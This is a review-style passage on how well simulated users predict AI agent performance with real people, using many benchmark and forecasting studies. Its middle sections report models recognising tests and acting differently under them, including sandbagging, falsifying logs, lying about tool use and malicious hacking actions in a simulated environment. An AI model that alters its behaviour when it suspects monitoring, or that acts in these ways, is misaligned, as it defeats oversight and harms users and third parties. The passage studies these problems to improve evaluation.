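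### When the conversation changes but the score doesn't

In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) checked whether simulators follow their own instructions. They used 375 tasks from a later version of the benchmark, which adds a phone company and a bank. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model playing the user. One of that model's instructions was to give information only after the agent asked for it.

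| Simulator | Agent's success rate | Conversations in which the simulator followed all its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The agent's success rate varied by 15.2 points across the seven simulators. Each simulator attempted each task only once, but if the simulators were equally good, chance would typically produce a spread of no more than about six points, so most of the difference is probably real.

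The most common violation was giving information too early. In one phone-company task, Qwen opened the conversation with its name and number before the agent had asked for either. The effect on the score was small and inconsistent. When the simulator gave information early, the agent succeeded 4.3 points less often on average but slightly more often in the median comparison.

In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked about 0.25 fewer questions on average when the simulator gave information early. It passed without having to show that it could get the information itself. If two agents differ mainly in how well they question a customer, a simulator that answers before they ask will tend to hide the difference.

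In a stranger violation on another task, Gemma 26B told the agent it was switching off airplane mode on its simulated phone but never did, and the agent still passed. Overall, 24.4% of the successful conversations contained at least one violation.

A simulated user can follow its instructions and still not behave like a person. Real customers, who have no rule against it, sometimes give their phone number without being asked. Jain and Sandhu had no human users, so we can't tell which of the seven success rates is closest to the rate with real people. They also used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write the criteria and judge the conversations, and checked only a small sample by hand.

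### Simulated users as judges

Some tests also ask the simulated user to rate the agent. Zhou and colleagues had participants fill in a short survey after each conversation, then had language models answer the same questions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option scale. It also gave higher ratings than people for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the agent had completed the task.

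The results of the automatic database check also often differ from people's judgments, although the check isn't generous in this way. Participants considered 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Both can be wrong. Participants couldn't see the database, so they could miss a wrong change to an order, while the check fails an agent that finds a reasonable solution the check's designers hadn't foreseen. The check also passes an agent that correctly refuses a request, which leaves the customer without what they wanted.

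So even a simulator that perfectly reproduced people's messages would not be enough to predict their satisfaction from the benchmark score.

### Deciding whether to trust an answer

An assistant's effect on people also depends on how readily they believe it. To measure this, Kaitlyn Zhou and others ran an experiment in *Rel-A.I.* (2025) that gave 50 people a series of questions, each with only the beginning of an AI's answer, including a phrase that expressed more or less certainty. The participants chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up themselves.

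In October 2026, Wang and Hu tried to reproduce the results with language models in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* They compared 15 figures across five subjects and three degrees of certainty. The table shows how often people and two of the larger models relied on the answer in four of these cases.

| Subject and certainty of the answer | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
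|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, strong | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Law, strong | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
| College mathematics, weak | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Law, weak | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

These figures come from a test that measured the probability each of four models assigned to relying on the answer. Mistral Small came closest to the human figures but was still off by 22.5 points on average. Predicting the overall human average in all 15 cases would give an error of 27.2 points. Both models in the table matched the main human pattern of relying more on confident answers than on hesitant ones.

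The simulated users were worse at predicting how reliance differs between subjects. Mistral Small's average error was 8.3 points, while Wang and Hu estimate that a second experiment with 50 people would differ from the first by about 3.5 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference would give an error of only 4.6 points, so for this purpose the simulated users were worse than no simulation.

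Different models also made errors in opposite directions. In a separate test, where models stated their choice outright, the smaller Phi 3.5 mini relied on answers with weak certainty 66% to 93% of the time, depending on the subject, while people did so 6% to 15% of the time. A developer testing whether customers would trust the assistant too much could therefore get very different results depending on which model played the customers. Giving Phi a variety of personas almost halved its error on the overall rates, from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but raised its error on the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

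The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, and Wang and Hu didn't test any of the leading commercial models, which might do better. They also had only one human experiment to compare against, and they didn't have the individual participants' answers or a record of which phrase went with which question. The results are good evidence against using these models to measure reliance, but weak evidence about language models in general.

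### Training simulators on human conversations

If assistant training produces unrealistic customers, an obvious remedy is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. Phan and colleagues did this with two models called MIMESIS, which have 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. The training had three stages:

1. The models learned to predict a person's next message, using 21.2 million examples from conversations between people and AI assistants.
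2. They then trained on 2,155 conversations in which users had explained why they wrote their messages and what they thought of the replies. From these, the models learned to write a private thought before each message.
3. Finally, they practised a range of simulation tasks and received rewards for realistic behaviour. One task covered 13 awkward habits that the researchers had found in the 2,155 conversations, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

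On τ-bench, the larger MIMESIS model had a calibration error of 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. Comparing one batch of people with others gave an error of 0.081, so by this measure the model predicted the agent's success about as well as a new batch of participants would.

The comparison may be flawed. Phan and colleagues say that GPT-5.5 was the agent in these tests, and they report a 63.6% success rate with real users. Zhou and colleagues found exactly the same rate for the older GPT-5.2, and the scores for agreement between people also match. If Phan and colleagues reused those human conversations, they compared a newer agent's results with simulated users against an older agent's results with real users.

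This would greatly affect the calibration errors. With the three leading commercial models playing the user, the agent's success rate rose to between 82.4% and 84.4%, but some of that increase could come from a better agent rather than easier users. MIMESIS would look accurate because it lowered the newer agent's success rate to the older one's, even though the newer agent might have done better with real users. Testing the GPT-5.5 agent with real people would settle the question.

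MIMESIS still doesn't write much like the participants. The larger model scored 51.8 out of 100 for similarity to people in communication style, while GPT-5.5 scored 55.2 and people scored 87.4 when compared with each other. This could matter if an agent behaves differently when a user's style reveals that the user is simulated. The smaller MIMESIS model, trained in the same way, had a calibration error of 0.137, twice that of the larger one.

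Phan and colleagues then trained new agents with MIMESIS as the user. They tested these agents, and others trained with GPT-5.5, on nine simulators that neither group had trained with. The MIMESIS-trained agents averaged 29.5 points and the others 26.1, so the benefit isn't limited to one simulator. But no people took part, and as with cross-play in cooperative games, the test can't reveal that agents handle a behaviour badly if none of the nine simulators produces it.

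Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, built a system called CUE that learns from about 170,000 conversations how people differ from simulators and from one another. CUE then writes instructions, with examples, that tell an ordinary language model how to act as a particular kind of user. They compared the simulated conversations with 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. The agent succeeded in 61% of those 483, and the table shows how far the success rate with simulated users was from that figure.

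| Model playing the user | Without CUE | With CUE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 points | 32 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 points | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 points | 12 points |

CUE made the simulated success rate much more accurate with Gemini, made almost no difference with GPT and made it less accurate with Llama. Judges found it harder to tell simulated users from people when either Gemini or GPT used CUE, so more realistic simulated users didn't reliably produce a more accurate success rate. With Gemini, a rival method scored highest on one measure of natural behaviour, which its developers had also used in designing it, but increased the error in the success rate from 21 points to 34.

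The agent's mistakes also remained somewhat different from those it made with people. Kantharuban and Mueller sorted the failures that were the agent's fault into types, such as using a tool wrongly or transferring the user to a human employee unnecessarily. With Gemini, 35% of these failures would have had to be of a different type to match the mix seen with people, and CUE lowered this to about 28%. With GPT, CUE lowered the figure from 24% to 18%, although the success rate became no more accurate.

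## Does a model treat a simulated person as it would a real one?

Suppose a developer tests whether a model could talk people out of their savings by having it try on a second language model that plays the victim. The test could mislead because the simulated victim gives in more or less easily than a person would. It could also mislead because the tested model recognises the test and holds back, or goes further than it would with a real victim. Making the simulated victim more realistic would reduce the first problem, but the tested model might still recognise the test from the rest of the scenario.

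### Attempts to persuade and their effects

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which avoids part of this problem by ignoring whether the persuasion works. A language model plays the user, and another model judges whether each message from the tested model is an attempt to persuade. The 600 topics fall into six categories, the most serious of which covers conduct that almost everyone would call harmful.

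The choice of simulated user made little difference to this measure. On the most harmful topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 56% to 65% of its first messages when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and in 57% to 74% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, depending on which of five judges was used. But the tested model writes its first message before the user can react to its arguments, so these figures can't show whether it would give up on a stubborn person or press harder on a wavering one.

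GPT-4o had instructions to persuade, but *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, without such instructions. The simulated user began with little belief in each claim. In its first messages, Qwen made no attempt to persuade the user on the most harmful topics, even after the researchers altered its internal activity to make it act "evil" or sycophantic. The two models are too different for us to attribute the whole gap in persuasion attempts to the instructions.

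A count of attempts can also rank models wrongly. Suppose one model tries to persuade 90% of the people it talks to and succeeds with 2% of those, while another tries with 30% and succeeds with 10% of those. The first changes the minds of 1.8% of its users and the second 3%, but the first looks three times as dangerous in a test that counts attempts.

Some tests with simulated targets do record an outcome. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another. But the target model has no money to lose, so its decision whether to pay may be very unlike a person's. Wang and Hu found large differences of this kind when they had models decide whether to rely on an AI's answer.

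Measuring changes in what people believe or do requires real participants. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political issues with language models and measured how much the participants' views changed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders.

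Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The participants, in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, talked to the model about public policy, finance or health, and some of their decisions had real-world stakes. The paper also examined whether particular techniques were associated with larger changes. Counting manipulative messages to simulated users helps predict harm only if that link is strong.

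A direct test of whether a model treats simulated and real people alike would give it the same persuasive task with both. The Attempt to Persuade Eval and DeepMind's experiments can't be combined into such a test because they used different tasks and measures.

Anthropic faced this gap in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a test in which the model runs a weeks-long influence campaign on simulated social media. The platforms ban accounts and limit posting, and Claude also plays the targeted users. A version with reduced safety training had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to discourage voting and 28.5 for one to inflame social divisions. The earlier Mythos 5 scored 24 and 23.5.

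The new scores fell within the range Anthropic associates with its higher level of manipulation risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish levels of ability near the threshold. Anthropic's definition of the higher level also depends on whether people trust the model and whether their changed beliefs last, which simulated users can't show. The caution is reasonable, but the test also gives no reason to think the campaigns would fail with real people.

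### How often models recognise a test

A language model receives only the conversation, so it can treat a simulated person differently only if something in the conversation reveals the simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often this happens with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They showed whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use.

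They also examined the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it replies. They looked for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, and more broadly for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
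|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The copy's reasoning suggests that it relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

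GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test when asked, but its own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only 26.8% of conversations. Almost all of those mentions came from one scenario, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations and had a rate of 43.7%. In 12 of the other 14 scenarios, the rate was below 3%. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, also distinguish between the ability to tell tests from real use and the tendency to do so. They examined both in four models that worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

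A model's internal activity may distinguish tests from real use even when its written reasoning doesn't mention the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to use this activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. In all six models studied, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that if given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a probe may be picking up differences in topic or format. It shows that the model's activity contains information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that this information affects what the model does.

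In an example Anthropic found, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many simulated months. The model declined to make major life decisions for the user and kept suggesting other people and a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but when researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, one of the descriptions was "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly mentioned the possibility that the scenario was a role-play or a consistency test. We can't tell from this one case whether the model would have been less careful with a real person.

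Training can make models mention tests more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of training meant to improve its abilities. On alignment tests, the share of its responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included none. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a rise from 20% to 80% during the later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tests very similar to some of its training material. A developer who trains a model with simulated users and then tests it with similar ones should therefore expect it to recognise many of the tests.

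### Better or worse behaviour under test

Developers worry mainly that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests designed to get Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often said it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to show what the model would do in a real situation (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025).

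A model may also behave worse if it treats the scenario as fictional, since it then has less reason to be careful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra worked on difficult hacking exercises with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated all the outside systems. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

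Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits.

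Even a model that recognises every test can often mistake real use for a test. In the table above, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. If 1% of a model's conversations were tests and it recognised all of them, about 84% of the conversations it classified as tests would still be real. A model that was less careful when it thought it was being tested would therefore be less careful mostly with real people.

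The measured effects on behaviour are mixed. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, earlier experiments showed that o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved. But during the training they studied, misbehaviour stayed high or increased in many tests even as metagaming became more common.

The changes between the end of that stage and o3's release also differed by test. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test that gives it a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the improvement in the first test came from better motives or from o3 learning not to write out its metagaming.

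In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to reason. Apollo was more cautious than Anthropic, concluding that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

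### Replaying real conversations

One way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real conversations. OpenAI described an early version of this method in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues developed it further:

1. They sample recent conversations between users and the current model, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
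3. Other language models search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. The resulting rates serve as forecasts. After the new model's release, the researchers measure the same behaviours in real conversations and compare.

GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as real ones, so replaying conversations largely removes the obvious cues. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect from the style of the earlier replies that it didn't write them.

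The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using a web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this to the user as a search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
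| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted it to within 5%. Replay's forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate rose.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, which cover 20 behaviours and three releases. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but reusing the previous model's rates would also give a high correlation, because behaviours that are common in one model tend to be common in the next.

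On the measure that Williams and colleagues chose in advance, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The forecasts were closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But assuming no change is bound to do badly on those behaviours, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

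Replay has a clearer advantage over one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses involved extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test predicted no change.

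OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, but the researchers revised them after the model's release to make the simulation more realistic. They had not yet looked at the outcomes. The revision improved the forecasts on average, but it made the one for harassment less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had estimated that about 47 replies in 100,000 would break its rules on harassment. The revised forecast was 37, and the measured rate was 63.

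### The same model in simulated and real use

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the results with its behaviour in real use. The model and the source of the user messages were the same, but the rates of some behaviours still differed considerably, and this accounted for most of the largest forecasting errors. They suspect the main cause was that the software that generated the replays differed from the software that runs ChatGPT. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

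This comparison shows that a model can behave differently in a simulation even when every user message comes from a real person. It doesn't show how the model would treat a simulated user. The customer-service experiments paired the same assistant with both people and simulators, but the two groups wrote different messages, which could change the assistant's behaviour whether or not it recognised the simulators.

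Coding agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, programs and online services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the results of the agent's actions, and asked a judge based on GPT-5.4 to tell the replays from real work. At first, the judge mistook the replay for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past results and read-only access to online services.

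OpenAI used this method to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Automated monitoring flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

The original conversations came from several models, so Astra's general tendency to mention tests more often may explain part of this gap. OpenAI gives more weight to a judge based on Sol, which misclassified Astra's replays as real work 42.6% of the time. But Astra may detect flaws that Sol misses. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. So suspicions stated in its reasoning don't explain its better record, but unstated ones could.

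### A replayed user can't respond

Suppose a user asks which of two flats to rent, the old model recommends one, and the user thanks it. In the replay, the new model asks about the user's budget instead. The recorded thanks no longer fits, and nobody is there to answer the question, so OpenAI's method stops after one new reply.

This may matter little for the average rate of misbehaviour per reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments. The factor of 2.5 above also includes the effect of using conversations shaped by GPT-5.2's earlier replies. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models, and if a new model led people to use it in new ways, the old conversations would be less useful for predicting its behaviour.

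Replaying a single reply makes it harder to study harm that builds up over many exchanges. The forecast rate of encouraging emotional reliance was a third of the actual rate, but the single-reply method may not be the cause, because the researchers also judged real conversations one reply at a time. For mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, OpenAI also uses simulated users who respond to the model as the conversation develops. OpenAI makes these conversations deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

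Like any test built on typical users, replay also tends to miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages and continues to use adversarial tests for such risks.

Another difficulty is that researchers outside the company can't see its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less often.

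Neither collection can show whether a new model's arguments would change anyone's mind, because the people in each were responding to an older model's arguments.

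## How can one check whether a stand-in predicts results with people?

The most direct check is to run several systems with both stand-ins and people and compare the results. Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *InterviewPlayground* with AI interviewers, language models that question people for market research, polling or social science. They tested five existing interviewers on three topics: obesity and weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. Each interviewer questioned 30 people on each topic for up to half an hour, making 15 studies with 450 participants. They also ran all 15 studies with simulated participants.

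Each simulated participant has a short description, 200 invented memories, and a low, medium or high setting for each of six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to share private matters. When the interviewer asks a question, a program retrieves the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting. A language model then writes the answer.

The researchers compared the simulated and human studies on 12 measures. The correlation was between 0.74 and 1 for ten of them, including how much relevant material the participants provided, how many leading questions the interviewer asked and how long the answers were. The correlation was weaker for the participants' overall experience (0.67) and comfort (0.60), and the simulation underpredicted both.

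With only 15 studies, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.85, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.74 means little. But there is good reason to expect comfort and experience to be the hardest to predict, because the human figures for these two come from what people said about themselves afterwards. For most other measures, the same language model scored both the human and the simulated transcripts, so any quirks in its scoring affected both sets of scores.

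The transcripts also suggest why comfort is hard to predict. People who disliked a question often said so only in the survey, not to the interviewer. Simulated participants tended to say things like "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer moved on. A developer relying on the simulation would therefore miss some cases where the interviewer presses someone who is silently uncomfortable. The simulation did reproduce the most common cause of a bad experience, which was the interviewer asking the same question repeatedly.

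Ivey and colleagues also set the simulation's mix of traits to match what participants in the human studies reported about themselves. For a new topic, a developer would have to guess that mix or survey people first.

### Ranking agents by user satisfaction

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators by how well their rankings of nine agents matched a ranking based on real users. The simulators took the users' place in 351 real sessions in which people had worked with an agent to make something, such as a web app or a game. A language model labelled the simulated users' reactions. Each agent gained points when a user accepted its work or ended the session, and lost points when a user corrected or rejected something. The ranking based on real users came from applying the same method to about 1,000 other real sessions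 per agent.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine agents form 36 pairs. The best simulator had a τ of 0.67. If there were no ties, it put 30 pairs in the right order and six in the wrong order.

A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched the overall behaviour of real users most closely, but its τ was only 0.44, meaning it ranked 26 pairs of agents correctly and ten incorrectly. The two simulators differ by only four pairs, so a different set of agents could easily reverse their order. MIMESIS, the trained simulator from the customer-service tests, scored lowest on ranking. It received only a goal and the agent's messages, which is a serious handicap when a user has to judge finished files.

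The reference has weaknesses too. The agent earns the same point when a user gives up in frustration as when a satisfied user leaves, because both end the session. The same language model labelled the real and simulated reactions, so the two rankings may both reflect its labelling errors.

A believable simulated user can miss the difference between two agents. In one example, the simulated user asked each agent for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the image files, while the other delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

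Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator to test whether existing checks would detect them. Three sets of checks from earlier research detected six, five and six of the faults. All three missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranks. In another case, cutting conversations short made the simulated users look more realistic on some measures, because the original simulator produced longer conversations than people did.

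Greater realism improved the estimates in a test of conversational search. Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, trained a classifier to tell real users from simulated ones. The classifier's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, stayed at 0.85 or above for every prompt they gave the simulator, but fell to 0.45 after they trained the simulator further on a signal from real users. Where real users found little, the prompted simulator overestimated search quality by 0.136 on a 0-to-1 scale, and it got a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where people got none. The trained simulator avoided this bias.

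### What a high correlation leaves out

Simulated scores can correlate perfectly with real ones and still be far too high or too low. Suppose three assistants succeed with 40%, 50% and 60% of people, and with 70%, 75% and 80% of simulated users. The correlation is 1, but the simulated scores are 20 to 30 points too high, and the gaps between assistants are half their real size. Correlation misses both errors because it stays the same when you add a constant to every simulated score or multiply them all by a positive number.

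*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends a form of the intraclass correlation coefficient that measures absolute agreement, not just consistent ranking. In this example, the coefficient is only about 0.13. The average error, here 25 percentage points, is easier to interpret and should appear alongside any correlation.

A high correlation can also hide ranking errors among similar systems. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined a common way to choose which agent to release, in which one language model plays the customers, another scores the conversations, and the developer picks the agent with the higher score. They tested 25 configurations of 14 models on shop and airline tasks from the successor to τ-bench. They compared the scores with how often each agent completed the task, judged mainly by automatic checks of the database.

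The rank correlation was 0.94. But when two agents' completion rates were less than 10 points apart, the procedure ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. About 30% of all pairs were less than 10 points apart, as were 55% of pairs in the top half, where a developer is most likely to be choosing.

The average of four judges' scores got 27 of the 87 close pairs wrong, the same number as the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to rank a pair when the gap was within the noise cut the error rate to 14.8% on the remaining pairs.

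Some of the 31% probably comes from noise in the reference. With roughly 150 conversations per configuration, each completion rate has a standard error of about 4 points, so some close pairs may be in the wrong order in the reference itself. More importantly, the reference is based on checks of whether an agent completed the task for a simulated customer, not a real one, so the study mainly tests the judge. Changing the model that played the customers barely altered the rank correlation (0.93), but this doesn't show that either model behaved like a real customer.

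The researchers would have learned almost nothing about the agent's success by asking people to rate the conversations. Three people rated 150 of the simulated conversations, and the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of those they found satisfactory, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. A developer has to decide whether success or satisfaction matters before choosing which human results to compare with.

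### Why very different systems make a stand-in look good

A simple model explains how 0.94 and 31% can occur together. Suppose a stand-in's score for each system equals the success rate with people plus an error, which varies between systems with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is

s / √(s² + 5²).

The correlation is 0.97 when the systems differ greatly (s = 20 points) and 0.51 when they are similar (s = 3 points), even though the stand-in makes the same errors in both cases. If the errors follow a bell curve, the stand-in will put two systems that are 20 points apart in the wrong order only 0.2% of the time, but two that are 2 points apart 39% of the time.

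A developer can therefore raise the correlation by adding a few terrible systems to the test, without improving the stand-in. A better check is to recalculate the correlation using only systems that might be released. The interviewing study has a similar problem, because each correlation combines five interviewers with three topics. A measure that differs mostly between topics could show a high correlation even if the simulation ranks the interviewers badly within each topic.

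Telling similar systems apart also takes many people. If two assistants each succeed about two-thirds of the time, it takes about 720 human sessions per assistant for a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors. When neither the stand-in nor a human trial can distinguish two systems, cost or speed may be a better basis for choosing.

### Choosing and training with a stand-in

As with Leela's odds networks, the candidate with the highest simulated score probably owes part of its lead to the stand-in's errors. In the same model, if the true success rates and the errors both follow a bell curve, the share of its apparent advantage over the average candidate that should carry over to people is

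s² / (s² + 5²).

When the systems being compared are very different, 94% of a system's lead over the average with the stand-in should carry over to people, but only 26% should when they are similar. A system that scores 10 points above the average of similar candidates with the stand-in should therefore be only about 2.6 points above it with people.

Training a system against a stand-in can make its scores less predictive of results with people. A developer who chooses among ten finished systems can only pick the one with the highest score, but training keeps changing a system in whatever way raises its score, including ways that help only with this stand-in. A correlation measured before training may therefore no longer hold afterwards.

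Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was an ordinary language model, and another was a model trained on users' messages from WildChat conversations. They then had 283 people use the assistants and say which they preferred.

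| Comparison | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model v. untrained | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator v. untrained | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the WildChat simulator v. trained with the role-playing model | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model had scored higher with that model, but people showed no clear preference for it over the untrained version. A larger WildChat simulator produced a better assistant on an automated benchmark, but a larger role-playing model didn't.

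Testing each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with revealed the problem. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the WildChat simulator, but the one trained with the WildChat simulator also did well with role-playing models. This check needs no human participants but, like cross-play, it misses any human behaviour that none of the simulators produces.

The automated benchmark correctly showed an improvement but may have overstated its size. Its language-model judges chose the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator over the untrained one 68.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for people. The tasks differed, so the judges may not account for the whole gap.

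Some researchers now also use the simulated user to supply the training reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to rate each reply before answering it. In 909 conversations that people had rated, the simulators' ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.4. Training a small assistant on such ratings raised the share of requirements it met on a benchmark from 28.8% to 41.4%, but a language model judged whether it had met them. Without testing the assistant with people, we can't tell how much of the gain would carry over to them.

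### When a new system changes the simulated user

In a fair comparison, two systems face the same kinds of people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention*, a paper on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, that the simulated people can differ between the two tests even when the developer gives the simulator identical descriptions of the user.

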